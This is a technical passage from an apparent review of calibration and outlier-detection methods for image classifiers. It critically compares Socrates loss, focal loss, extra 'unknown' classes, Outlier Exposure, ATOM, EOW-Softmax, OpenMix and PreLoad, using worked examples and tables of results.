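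The unknown term has more influence when the network's prediction contradicts the label. Consider again the photograph with probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.2 for dog, 0.1 for fox and 0.2 for unknown, and suppose that its label is "fox". The strongest alternative is "cat", so β is 0.3. The table gives the size and direction of the gradient step on two logits, with t = 0.3 for the losses that have an adaptive target and γ = 2 for those with a focal term:

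| Loss | Effect on "fox" | Effect on "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | up 0.90 | down 0.20 |
| Focal loss | up 1.10 | down 0.24 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | up 0.20 | up 0.50 |
| Socrates loss, β fixed | up 0.37 | up 0.05 |

Socrates loss responds to the contradictory label less strongly than focal loss and more strongly than Self-Adaptive Training. It raises the unknown class by 0.05, a tenth as much as Self-Adaptive Training does, but the rise is 0.29 if the implementation also lets the gradient pass through β.

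With α = 0.999, however, the target t would not fall as low as 0.3. Even if the probability of "fox" stayed at 0.1 for 300 epochs, t would only fall to about 0.77. For this photograph, the step would then lower the "unknown" logit, whether or not the gradient passes through β. Because the target changes so slowly, the unknown term can raise p_u from very low values but gives it little support at 0.2.

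### What the unknown class does during training

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues trained a 16-layer VGG on CIFAR-100 and tracked its predictions on validation images. The average probabilities of the unknown class and the correct class both rose over the epochs, with the correct class generally staying higher. "Unknown" also became the network's top prediction increasingly often.

The Socrates loss paper attributes the late rise in the unknown class's probability to β. But in the paper's plots, β is highest early in training and then gradually declines, so it cannot explain the timing alone. The weight on the unknown term is β (1 − t), where 1 − t starts at zero and, with α = 0.999, can't exceed about 0.1 after 100 epochs or 0.26 after 300. The unknown class may therefore gain probability late in training partly because the target changes slowly, which gives the unknown term almost no weight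 before then.

On average, the network assigned a higher probability to "unknown" when it failed to predict the correct class than when it succeeded. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues take this as evidence that the network assigns probability to the unknown class "precisely when it fails".

The finding is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. When the network is right, the correct class usually takes most of the probability and leaves less for every other output, so most of the wrong classes would probably pass the same test. The test is also partly circular. If a success requires the predicted class to match the label, an image whose top prediction is "unknown" counts as a failure, so the failures automatically include the images with the highest p_u. A stronger test would check whether p_u identifies errors better than the confidence in the predicted class does.

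### Does the theory explain the calibration?

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues offer two theoretical results as reasons to expect better calibration: Socrates loss produces smaller gradients than cross-entropy when confidence is high, and it is an upper bound on a regularised KL divergence.

The gradient result concerns the inflation of logits late in training, which weaker gradients on confidently classified images should reduce. The proof writes the derivative of Socrates loss with respect to p_y as the derivative of cross-entropy multiplied by

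g = (1 − p_y)^γ − γ p_y (1 − p_y)^(γ−1) log p_y

plus an extra part that contains the unknown class. Mukhoti and colleagues had derived the same factor g for ordinary focal loss in 2020. With γ = 2, it is 0.03 at p_y = 0.9, so a confidently classified image has only 3% of its usual influence. The factor is 0.60 at p_y = 0.5 and 1.22 at p_y = 0.1. Below a probability of about 0.3, focal loss has larger gradients than cross-entropy.

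Some experimental evidence supports this mechanism, but it comes from networks trained with focal loss. Mukhoti and colleagues trained 50-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and measured the overall size of the weights in the last layer. The focal-loss networks started out with larger weights than the cross-entropy network, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated.

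In *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, Kimura and Naganuma (2024) add that the gradients on well-classified images are smaller only when γ is at least 1, as it is in all the Socrates experiments. They also argue that focal loss reduces the curvature of the loss surface, meaning how sharply the loss changes around a given set of weights, and conjecture that this is one reason for its better calibration.

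The second result needs two definitions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities p are from a target distribution q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q_k log( q_k / p_k )

The KL divergence between the label distribution q and the prediction p is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. An ordinary label puts all of q's probability on one class y, so the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy, −log p_y. The entropy H[p] = −Σ p_k log p_k measures how spread out the prediction is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal probability.

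The claimed bound is

L ≥ KL(q‖p) − γ H[p] + β Δ, with Δ = (1 − t)(γ p_y log p_u − log p_u)

The proof replaces the focal term (1 − p_y)^γ with 1 − γ p_y, which is never larger when γ is at least 1, and then rearranges. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues interpret the result to mean that reducing L makes the prediction fit the label, while the entropy term discourages overconfidence by favouring spread-out predictions. The last term is supposed to add the influence of the unknown class.

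Without that last term, this is again a known result about focal loss. Mukhoti and colleagues proved it in 2020, and Kimura and Naganuma derived a version that uses cross-entropy instead of the KL divergence.

The bound is also very loose. For the same photograph with the label "cat", γ = 2 and t = 1, the loss is 0.17 and the right-hand side is 0.69 − 2 × 1.22 = −1.75. The loss can't be negative anyway, so the bound gives no new information. With γ = 2 and t = 1, the right-hand side is negative for every image whose labelled class has a probability above 0.5, which includes all the images on which the network is confidently right.

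The entropy interpretation of focal loss needs qualifying because, as Mukhoti and colleagues point out, with ordinary labels the loss acts only on the labelled class's share of the entropy, −p_y log p_y. That share is largest when p_y is about 0.37, so it discourages very high confidence but does not favour moving the freed probability to "unknown" over a wrong class. In their experiments, entropy on misclassified test images was consistently but only marginally higher with focal loss than with cross-entropy.

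AIhub's *Improving calibration by relating focal loss temperature scaling and properness* (2024), a research summary by one of the researchers, gives a more informative account of the focal part. Focal loss is equivalent to a proper loss applied to a sharpened version of the network's probabilities. When the loss is at its minimum, the sharpened probabilities are the correct ones, so the network's own probabilities are less extreme than they should be. This is why the minimum in the earlier example was at 0.63 rather than 0.8.

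Neither proof establishes anything about the unknown class. Both simplify by setting t = 1, the value at the start of training. The factor 1 − t is then zero, which removes the unknown term from the loss, the extra part from the gradient and Δ from the bound. This leaves focal loss on a network with one additional output, and training with that loss pushes the additional output towards zero.

The arguments don't extend easily to smaller values of t. In the gradient proof, Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues say that the extra part lies between 0 and 1, but its two terms are both negative whenever t is below 1 and β is above 0. The derivative of cross-entropy is also negative, so the extra part makes the combined derivative larger in magnitude, not smaller. One of the two terms is also a derivative with respect to p_u, although the formula is meant to give the derivative with respect to p_y. The conclusion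 probably still holds at high confidence, because the focal term shrinks the unknown term along with everything else, but the proof doesn't establish this.

The KL bound requires its target q to be a probability distribution, but for t below 1 the weights in the loss, t and β (1 − t), add up to less than one unless β is 1. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues say that they neglected the errors introduced by replacing the focal term and did not analyze them in detail. They acknowledge that these errors could accumulate on complex problems and affect the model's stability and convergence.

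## What does training on real outlier images add?

Socrates loss and its predecessors use only images of the known classes for training, so the training set contains nothing like the teapot. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) measured how outlier images affect calibration on CIFAR-10. A ResNet trained on all ten classes had an ECE of 1.1 points after temperature scaling. Networks trained on six of the classes and tested on all ten, so that 40% of the test images were outliers, had an ECE of 34.6 points before temperature scaling and 23.0 after.

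One remedy is to include outliers in the training data, but researchers disagree about what the network should learn to output for them.

### An extra class or a uniform target

The direct method is to label every outlier "unknown" and train a (K+1)-way classifier with ordinary cross-entropy:

- for an image of a known class, L = −log p_y
- for an outlier, L = −log p_u

Training on real outlier images needs no abstention penalty, payoff or adaptive target, because the outliers are labelled as unknown. Object detectors have long used a similar "background" class to discard regions that contain no object of interest.

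The alternative keeps K outputs and trains the network to give an outlier the same probability for every known class:

- for an image of a known class, L = −log p_y
- for an outlier, L = −(1/K) × (log p_1 + … + log p_K)

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, call this the entropic open-set loss. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use the same formula but weight the outlier term, by 0.5 in their image experiments. They usually use it to fine-tune a network that has already learned the known classes.

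The two targets move the logits differently. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a teapot probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.2 for dog, 0.1 for fox and 0.2 for unknown. With the same three known logits but no unknown output, the probabilities would be 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The table gives the size and direction of one gradient step on each logit:

| Target for the teapot | Cat | Dog | Fox | Unknown |
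|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | down 0.50 | down 0.20 | down 0.10 | up 0.80 |
| Uniform | down 0.29 | up 0.08 | up 0.21 | – |

Training outlier images toward the extra class pushes all the known logits down, while training them toward a uniform target only evens those logits out. With three known classes, the uniform target's loss is the same whether the logits are all 10 or all −10.

Dhamija and colleagues' second loss, the Objectosphere loss, also controls the size of the network's response. It acts on the feature vector F, the numbers in the last hidden layer from which the network computes its logits. If the output layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero and the probabilities uniform. The Objectosphere loss therefore adds a penalty to the entropic open-set loss:

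- for an image of a known class, λ × max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²
- for an outlier, λ × ‖F‖²

Here ‖F‖ is the length of the feature vector, ξ (xi) is the minimum length wanted for known classes, and λ (lambda) is the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, a long feature vector can also produce equal logits if it points in a direction that doesn't affect any logit, but a small change to the image could shift the prediction towards one class. Dhamija and colleagues proved that with the penalty, the loss for an outlier is at its minimum only when the feature vector is zero.

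They checked this on a network trained to read MNIST digits, with handwritten letters as outliers. Under plain cross-entropy, the average length of F was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for unfamiliar test images. Under the Objectosphere loss, the averages were 76.8 and 2.2. The entropic open-set loss alone gave 50.1 and 1.5, so most of the reduction for unfamiliar images came from the uniform target.

### The dispute over the extra class

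Dhamija and colleagues object that an extra class forces all outliers into one region of the feature space, whatever known class they resemble. If the network is instead trained to assign outliers equal probability across the known classes, a picture of a wolf can activate the same features as "dog", as long as it activates them weakly, and the network need not use capacity for features specific to outliers.

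To test this, they set a threshold on the highest known-class probability so that the network accepted a fixed share of the outliers. They then counted the known-class images that it both accepted and classified correctly. These are the percentages when it accepts 1% of the outliers:

| Known classes and training outliers | Test outliers | Plain classifier | Extra class | Entropic open-set | Objectosphere |
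|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, Latin letters | Devanagari characters | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| MNIST digits, Latin letters | CIFAR-10 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10, half of CIFAR-100 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10, half of CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 46.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 |

The extra class does much worse than the uniform target on Devanagari, an Indian script. On photographs the two are nearly level, and against SVHN the extra class beats the entropic open-set loss, which does worse than a classifier trained without outliers. The digit network had only two features, so that its feature space could be plotted, while the photograph network had 1,024. Two features may have left too little room for a separate class.

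Dhamija and colleagues got their best results on photographs, 43.3% for CIFAR-100 and 54.5% for SVHN, by multiplying the Objectosphere network's probabilities by ‖F‖. The gain comes from this rejection score, not from the training target.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found a reject class less competitive than a uniform target, but they gave no numbers for it.

In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) defend the extra class. They trained a network with plain cross-entropy on labelled outliers and called it the Deep Abstaining Classifier, reusing the name of an earlier method that some of them had developed. The outliers were 100,000 web images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. The table compares their network with Outlier Exposure by the percentage of known-class images that each method wrongly flags when its threshold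 catches 95% of the outliers.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10, extra class | CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-100, extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 4.8 | 2.0 | 42.9 | 40.5 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 12.1 | 0.1 | 57.5 | 9.3 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 17.3 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 23.4 |
| Random noise | 0.7 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 13.3 |

The extra class looks far better on scenes, but the comparison is not like for like because Thulasidasan and colleagues took the Outlier Exposure figures from the original paper, where the networks were fine-tuned for ten epochs. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that training with outliers from the start works better, cutting their average error on this measure from 9.5% to 6.2% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the extra-class results for SVHN and noise also had standard deviations of 12 to 15 points across training runs, so the differences between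 the two methods on those test sets are not meaningful.

### How closely the two targets are related

A fairer comparison comes from Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, who first worked out what each loss would produce if training reached its minimum. Let r be the probability that an image belongs to the known classes at all, and q_k the probability of class k if it does. The ideal outputs are

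- with an extra class, p_k = r × q_k and p_u = 1 − r
- with a uniform target, p_k = r × q_k + (1 − r) / K

The uniform target therefore gives the same result as the extra class, except that it divides the unknown probability equally among the known classes. For example, an image might have r = 0.9 and, if it belongs to a known class, be a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. The extra-class network should output 0.63 for cat, 0.27 for dog, 0 for fox and 0.10 for unknown. The uniform-target network should output 0.66 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.03 for fox.

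Dividing the unknown probability among the known classes loses information. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a photograph of that side should get an equal probability for each. If the training outliers are poker chips, a uniform target trains the network to give the same output for a chip, so the output can't distinguish the two. An extra-class network would give the chip a p_u near one and the coin a p_u near zero.

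For calibration, the same formulas imply that renormalising an extra-class network's probabilities recovers q_k. A network trained with a uniform target has no separate estimate of r, so if an ordinary image of a cat looks slightly like an outlier, the network's confidence moves towards 1/K by an amount that can't be determined from its output.

In practice, the two targets detect outliers about equally well. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both kinds of network with the same architecture, schedule and outliers, which were nearly nine million photographs from OpenImages. They scored the extra-class network in two ways, by p_u and by the highest known-class probability. The last three columns give the percentage of outliers that a network accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images, so lower is better. The "other CIFAR set" is CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 networks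 and CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 networks.

| Known classes | Network and score | Accuracy | Average | SVHN | Other CIFAR set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain classifier | 95.2 | 53.0 | 47.9 | 60.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 95.1 | 15.2 | 9.6 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Extra class, p_u | 95.2 | 18.8 | 2.4 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Extra class, highest known | 95.2 | 16.5 | 7.5 | 55.2 |
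| CIFAR-100 | Plain classifier | 77.2 | 67.6 | 75.5 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 77.2 | 35.0 | 47.4 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Extra class, p_u | 77.6 | 31.1 | 11.6 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Extra class, highest known | 77.6 | 33.3 | 37.1 | 84.5 |

Across five combinations of known classes and training outliers, Outlier Exposure accepted an average of 19.5% of outliers, and the classifier with an extra class accepted 19.3% or 19.6%, depending on the score. The plain classifier accepted 60.8%. These averages include two kinds of artificial noise that are easy to detect, but they still show that neither training target is clearly better.

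The choice of score has more effect on individual test sets. The unknown-class probability is excellent at detecting house numbers but poor at detecting outliers that resemble the known classes. The highest known-class probability is low if the image looks like an outlier or if the network splits its probability among the known classes, so it depends less on the training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend this score when nobody knows what outliers to expect.

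Training on outliers did not reduce accuracy much in any of these networks, and sometimes it raised it. In a separate experiment with nine groups of animals from ImageNet, accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.1% with Outlier Exposure and to 97.5% with an extra class. Hendrycks and colleagues reduced their CIFAR-10 error from 5.2% to 4.3% by training with outliers from the start, though fine-tuning left it almost unchanged. A likely reason for the gains is that the network learns better internal features from the many additional images.

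### What happened to calibration

The extra-class experiments described so far measured outlier detection, and in some cases accuracy, but not calibration. The calibration figures come from Hendrycks and colleagues, who tested Outlier Exposure, which has no extra class.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested each network on equal numbers of known-class images and outliers. They counted every answer to an outlier as wrong, so the ideal confidence for an outlier was zero. But the confidence of a K-way softmax can't fall below 1/K, which is 0.1 for ten classes. An unknown class would remove this limit. They instead rescaled the confidence c to (c − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), which ranges from zero to one.

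The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points, over bins of about 100 images each. This measure is close to the adaptive ECE. All the networks also used temperature scaling, fitted on known-class images.

| Known classes | Temperature scaling only | With Outlier Exposure | With Outlier Exposure and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
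| CIFAR-100 | 11.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Outlier Exposure removed between two-fifths and four-fifths of the error that remained after temperature scaling. But half the test images were outliers, and lowering confidence on those would improve the result even if calibration on the known classes got worse. These figures can't be compared with the ECE values for Socrates loss, which come only from known-class images.

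The share of outliers during training also matters for an extra class, since r depends on it in Bitterwolf and colleagues' formulas. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of outliers and known-class images correctly gives a photograph a p_u of 0.1. If only one image in a hundred is an outlier when the network is in use, Bayes' rule lowers the correct value to about 0.001. The network's known-class probabilities would still add up to 0.9 instead of 0.999, so it would be underconfident. Practitioners can correct for this if they know the real share of outliers, but it is often unknown.

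### No set of outliers represents everything unknown

A network can learn to recognise its training outliers yet still accept many other unknown images. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed this by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with only SVHN house numbers as outliers. When scored by p_u, the extra-class network rejected every SVHN test image at the usual threshold, but it accepted 55% of CIFAR-100 images, 68% of celebrity face photographs and 100% of uniform random noise images.

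Training on a large and varied set of outliers does not ensure that a network will reject outliers that resemble the known classes. In the OpenImages experiment, the CIFAR-100 networks trained on nine million outliers all accepted more CIFAR-10 images than the plain classifier did. Similarly, a medical classifier might learn to reject photographs of furniture but still label a new disease as a familiar one.

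Results on these near outliers depend heavily on where the training outliers come from. When Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced OpenImages with 80 Million Tiny Images, the share of CIFAR-100 images that the CIFAR-10 network accepted when using p_u as the score fell from 72% to 25%. With Outlier Exposure, the share fell from 54% to 26%. Both CIFAR sets were drawn from Tiny Images, so the training outliers came from the same source as the test outliers, an advantage that a real application would rarely have. Its creators have since withdrawn Tiny Images because it contained offensive pictures.

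Outliers can also differ from the known classes in ways unrelated to their content. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that if the two sets of images are resized with different methods, the network can separate them by the traces this leaves, reaching 100% training accuracy but failing on new outliers.

Outliers need to be similar enough to the known classes to make the task difficult. Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit classifier with letters as outliers protected it against CIFAR photographs, but training it with CIFAR photographs did not protect it against letters. Outliers also need variety. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes, it scored 78.5, 85.1 and 85.3 out of 100 on a detection measure. The number of images mattered less, and 50,000 pictures from Tiny Images worked almost as well as the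 full collection.

*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) automatically selects difficult outliers for a network with an extra class. Before each epoch, the current network computes p_u for 400,000 candidates. ATOM skips a set fraction with the lowest p_u and trains on the 100,000 with the next lowest values. It also trains on outliers with small pixel changes chosen to make the network accept them.

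Compared with the same training on randomly chosen outliers, this selection cut the average share of outliers accepted across six test sets from 51.5% to 32.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 2.7% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10. Training on outliers with changed pixels helps when someone is trying to fool the network. When test outliers were changed in this way, the share accepted by a CIFAR-10 network trained with Outlier Exposure rose from 3.7% to 99.9%, while ATOM accepted 20.6%.

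The algorithm skips the bottom of the list because some of the hardest images there aren't outliers. Tiny Images contains many near-duplicates of CIFAR pictures, and labelling them "unknown" teaches the network to reject images from its known classes. On CIFAR-100, ATOM accepted 44.4% of test outliers when it skipped nothing and 26.9% when it skipped the lowest eighth. Skipping three-quarters raised the figure back to 38.6%, because the remaining outliers were too easy. Difficult outliers can cause another problem. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave them more weight in Outlier Exposure, their network became slightly worse at detecting noise.

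Chen and colleagues then replaced Tiny Images with a version of ImageNet with far fewer near-duplicates of the CIFAR pictures. On this dataset, the hardest outliers worked best, and the share of outliers accepted on CIFAR-100 fell from 32.3% to 15.5%. That 17-point drop is several times the average difference between the extra class and the uniform target in Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment.

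## Can generated outliers take the place of real ones?

Wang and colleagues train the unknown class on artificial feature vectors instead of outlier photographs. Their algorithm computes these vectors from the network during training. They call the method Energy-based Open-World Softmax (EOW-Softmax).

### How EOW-Softmax makes its outliers

The outputs and loss are the same as for an extra class trained on real outliers, except that the outlier term has weight λ, so the loss on an artificial feature vector is −λ log p_u.

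The algorithm finds the vectors by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampling method that moves a point in many steps. Each step goes downhill on a function E, called the energy, and adds some random noise:

new z = z − (a / 2) × ∂E/∂z + noise

Here z is the feature vector and a is the step size. The energy defines a probability density proportional to exp(−E), so points with low energy are likely. With enough small steps and the right amount of noise, SGLD produces points that follow this density. Wang and colleagues take 100 steps per round and use the current network each time, so the outliers change as the network learns.

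The stated energy is E = log p_u. Minimizing this energy lowers p_u, so the steps lead to vectors that the network classifies as known. Suppose z is a single number used as the logit of the only known class, and the unknown logit is 0. At z = 0, p_u is 0.5. Two steps with a = 2 and no noise lower it to 0.38 and then 0.25. Training then labels this point "unknown" and pushes the unknown logit up with a gradient of 0.75, before multiplying by the weight λ.

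This resembles the way ATOM picks difficult outliers, but nobody has to supply the candidates. It also carries the same risk, because some artificial vectors may land among those of real cats.

Another drawback of feature vectors is that one inserted halfway through the network can train only the layers after that point. If the earlier layers turn a photograph of a teapot into cat-like features, the later layers cannot detect the error.

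### Does the unknown class measure how rare an input is?

Wang and colleagues argue that the total probability of the known classes, 1 − p_u, ends up proportional to the density of the training data. Common kinds of input would get a high total and rare ones a low total. The proof has three steps:

1. Let q be the density proportional to 1 − p_u. To bring q closer to the data density, as measured by the KL divergence, training should raise 1 − p_u on real data and lower it on points sampled from q.
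2. Lowering 1 − p_u on points sampled from q has the same gradient, up to a positive factor, as raising p_u on points sampled in proportion to p_u. This works because the two probabilities add up to one, so any change in one is the opposite change in the other.
3. The loss on real images, −log p_y, is at least as large as −log(1 − p_u), because p_y is only part of the known total. Minimising the EOW-Softmax loss therefore minimises an upper bound on a quantity with the right gradient.

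An upper bound would normally be a weak point, but this one does little harm. The loss on a real image splits exactly into two parts:

−log p_y = −log( p_y / (1 − p_u) ) − log(1 − p_u)

The first part of the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the renormalised probabilities. The second depends only on how probability is divided between the known classes and the unknown class. A flexible enough network can minimise both at once.

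However, the energy stated in the paper, log p_u, has the wrong sign for step 2. That step requires samples in proportion to p_u, which corresponds to an energy of −log p_u, but log p_u gives a density proportional to 1/p_u. In the one-number example, an energy of −log p_u would move p_u up from 0.5 to 0.62 and then 0.71, a point that the network already classifies as unknown. The gradient on the unknown logit would then be 0.29 instead of 0.75.

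The main conclusion still holds in a weaker form. If sampling is exact and training reaches the minimum, the proof's sign makes r = 1 − p_u proportional to the data density until r reaches its ceiling of 1. With the stated sign, r is no longer proportional to the density, but r / (1 − r)² is. In both cases r rises with the density, so rarer inputs get more unknown probability.

The sampling in the experiments was far from exact. Wang and colleagues used a step size of 2, for which the SGLD formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.41, but they set the standard deviation to 0.001. With so little noise, the algorithm is almost plain gradient descent, and whether it finds difficult or easy outliers depends on the sign of the gradient term. The formulas as printed give difficult outliers, which are more useful for training but are not the samples the proof assumes.

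Even a correct proof would not explain good calibration on the known classes, because density measures how common an image is, not how often the network's answer is right. Suppose one kind of cat photograph is half as common as the most common kind. If r were strictly proportional to density, the rarer kind would have a known total of at most 0.5, so the network's confidence could not exceed 0.5 even if it always recognised these photographs. The theory gives a reason to expect low confidence on teapots, but the evidence for a lower ECE on ordinary test images comes from the experiments.

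### Calibration and accuracy

Wang and colleagues compared EOW-Softmax with nine other ways of training or correcting a network. The table shows the ECE in percentage points, computed with 15 bins, with accuracy in brackets. All values are averages of five runs.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 1.73 (98.3) | 6.30 (90.5) | 19.1 (71.6) | 25.2 (46.7) |
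| Label smoothing | 1.68 (98.8) | 2.70 (90.7) | 3.30 (71.9) | 5.60 (47.2) |
| Temperature scaling | 1.32 (95.1) | 3.10 (89.8) | 2.50 (69.8) | 4.80 (45.0) |
| JEM | 1.56 (97.2) | 3.30 (90.4) | 2.46 (70.3) | 5.42 (46.0) |
| DBLE | 0.97 (98.7) | 1.50 (90.9) | 1.10 (71.0) | 3.60 (46.5) |
| EOW-Softmax | 0.88 (98.9) | 1.57 (90.2) | 1.08 (71.3) | 3.45 (47.0) |

On the three sets of photographs, EOW-Softmax removes between 75% and 94% of the plain network's calibration error and changes accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Temperature scaling loses accuracy here only because part of the training data had to be set aside to fit the temperature.

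The closest competing method is DBLE, which classifies images by distance in feature space and has no unknown class. The two methods differ by at most 0.15 points of ECE on any dataset, and DBLE is slightly better on CIFAR-10, so calibration this good evidently doesn't require an unknown class.

The Joint Energy-based Model (JEM) also trains a classifier with SGLD, but it has no extra class and uses separate objectives for labels and for modelling the images. This kind of training is known to be difficult. In *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute instability and poor samples in such models to SGLD and use adversarial training instead.

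The weight λ affects the calibration error, though not enough to undo the benefit. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 2.11 points with λ = 1, 1.57 with λ = 0.1 and 3.37 with λ = 0.01. On CIFAR-100, the same weights gave 1.33, 1.08 and 2.31, all far below the plain network's 19.1. Wang and colleagues did not test whether random feature vectors would work as well, so it is unclear how much the elaborate sampling contributes.

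They did vary where in the network the sampling takes place. Each SGLD step needs a gradient through every layer between z and the output, so sampling whole images is the slowest option. These are the results for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, timed on a Tesla K80, a graphics processor from 2014:

| Where SGLD runs | Seconds per iteration | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 25.15 | 73.9 | 1.89 |
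| After stage 1 | 10.31 | 73.2 | 2.09 |
| After stage 2 | 5.21 | 73.5 | 1.73 |
| After stage 3 | 2.37 | 73.1 | 2.17 |

With batches of 64 images and 200 epochs, a full run would take about 45 days when sampling pixels and a little over four days when sampling at the last stage. Calibration is almost as good at the last stage. Without a timing for ordinary training, the overhead compared with a plain classifier is unknown.

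Every ECE in this table is well above the 1.08 points in the main comparison, and every accuracy is higher too, although the dataset and architecture are the same. The paper doesn't explain why. If unexplained changes in the set-up can move the ECE by 0.6 to 1.1 points, then the lead of 0.02 over DBLE on CIFAR-100 is too small to be evidence of better calibration.

### Tests on corrupted images and outliers

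Wang and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-100 network on images with 19 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. EOW-Softmax generally had the lowest average ECE of the four methods they compared. JEM's results varied more across types of corruption.

The outlier test mixed the CIFAR-100 test images with either CIFAR-10 images or SVHN images of house numbers. Every answer to an outlier counted as wrong, and accuracy was measured only on answers that met a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, accuracy on the mixture with CIFAR-10 was 69.0% for EOW-Softmax and 58.9% for the plain network. On the mixture with SVHN, it was 32.7% for EOW-Softmax and 26.9% for the plain network.

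A fixed threshold favours any network that is generally less confident, because fewer of its answers pass. Without the share of images answered, this could explain part of the advantage. The second result is also poor in absolute terms. The task is hard because SVHN has more than twice as many test images as CIFAR-100, but two-thirds of the answers EOW-Softmax gave with over 75% confidence were still wrong. Most of these errors must have been on house numbers, since the network is well calibrated on CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues' results show that classifiers with an extra class trained on real photographs reject house numbers much more reliably.

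### Blending outliers with known images

*OpenMix* starts from real outliers and turns them into something closer to the known classes. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenMix*, wanted to help networks recognise their own errors. They reasoned that a photograph of a teapot is too unlike a misclassified cat to be a good training example for this. Their algorithm therefore blends each outlier with a training image, pixel by pixel:

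blend = m × known image + (1 − m) × outlier

The label has the same proportions. A blend of 60% cat and 40% teapot gets a target of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "unknown", so the loss on a blend is

L = −[ m log p_y + (1 − m) log p_u ]

This is the loss from Self-Adaptive Training with m in place of the adaptive target t. The algorithm draws m at random for each blend from a distribution that usually gives values between 0.3 and 0.7. Ordinary training images still use plain cross-entropy loss, and on the CIFAR datasets ordinary and blended images have equal weight.

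The outliers were 300,000 web images, from which pictures of the CIFAR classes had been removed. Blending with generated outliers, in the form of random noise, also helped, but real pictures worked better.

The soft "unknown" label and the blending seem to need each other. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for a 110-layer ResNet:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 94.3 | 73.3 |
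| Extra class, unblended outliers | 94.0 | 71.4 |
| Blended outliers, uniform target instead of extra class | 93.8 | 72.6 |
| OpenMix | 95.0 | 75.8 |

Either ingredient alone lowers accuracy, but the two together raise it. The unknown class may not be the reason for the gain, though. Mixup, an older technique that blends pairs of training images from the known classes, reached accuracies of 94.7% and 75.1% in the same comparison without any outliers. RegMixup, a later variant, reached 95.1% and 76.2%, slightly more than OpenMix.

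Blending also loses much of the benefit of real outliers for outlier detection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the plain ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 51.7% of outliers across six test sets. OpenMix accepted 39.7%, and Outlier Exposure, which used the same web images unblended, accepted 5.3%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 81.7%, 74.7% and 59.9%. Zhu and colleagues mainly report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and give no ECE, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

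### An unknown logit that grows with distance

Neither method deals much with inputs extremely far from the training data, where networks with the common ReLU activation are known to be overconfident. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so as an input is scaled up, the network eventually stays on one linear piece, where its logits grow linearly. Usually one logit grows faster than the others, which drives the probability of its class towards one. An extra class with an ordinary logit doesn't reliably prevent this, because a known class's logit may still grow fastest.

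Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solve this by changing the formula for the unknown logit. Their method, PreLoad, squares each feature F_j:

unknown logit = w_1 F_1² + … + w_d F_d² + b

All the weights w_j must be positive. The known logits remain linear in the features, so the unknown logit overtakes them when the features become large enough. For example, with a single feature F, the logit for "cat" might be 2F and the unknown logit 0.1F² − 5. At F = 10 the logits are 20 and 5, so "cat" has almost all the probability. At F = 30 they are 60 and 85, so "unknown" has almost all of it.

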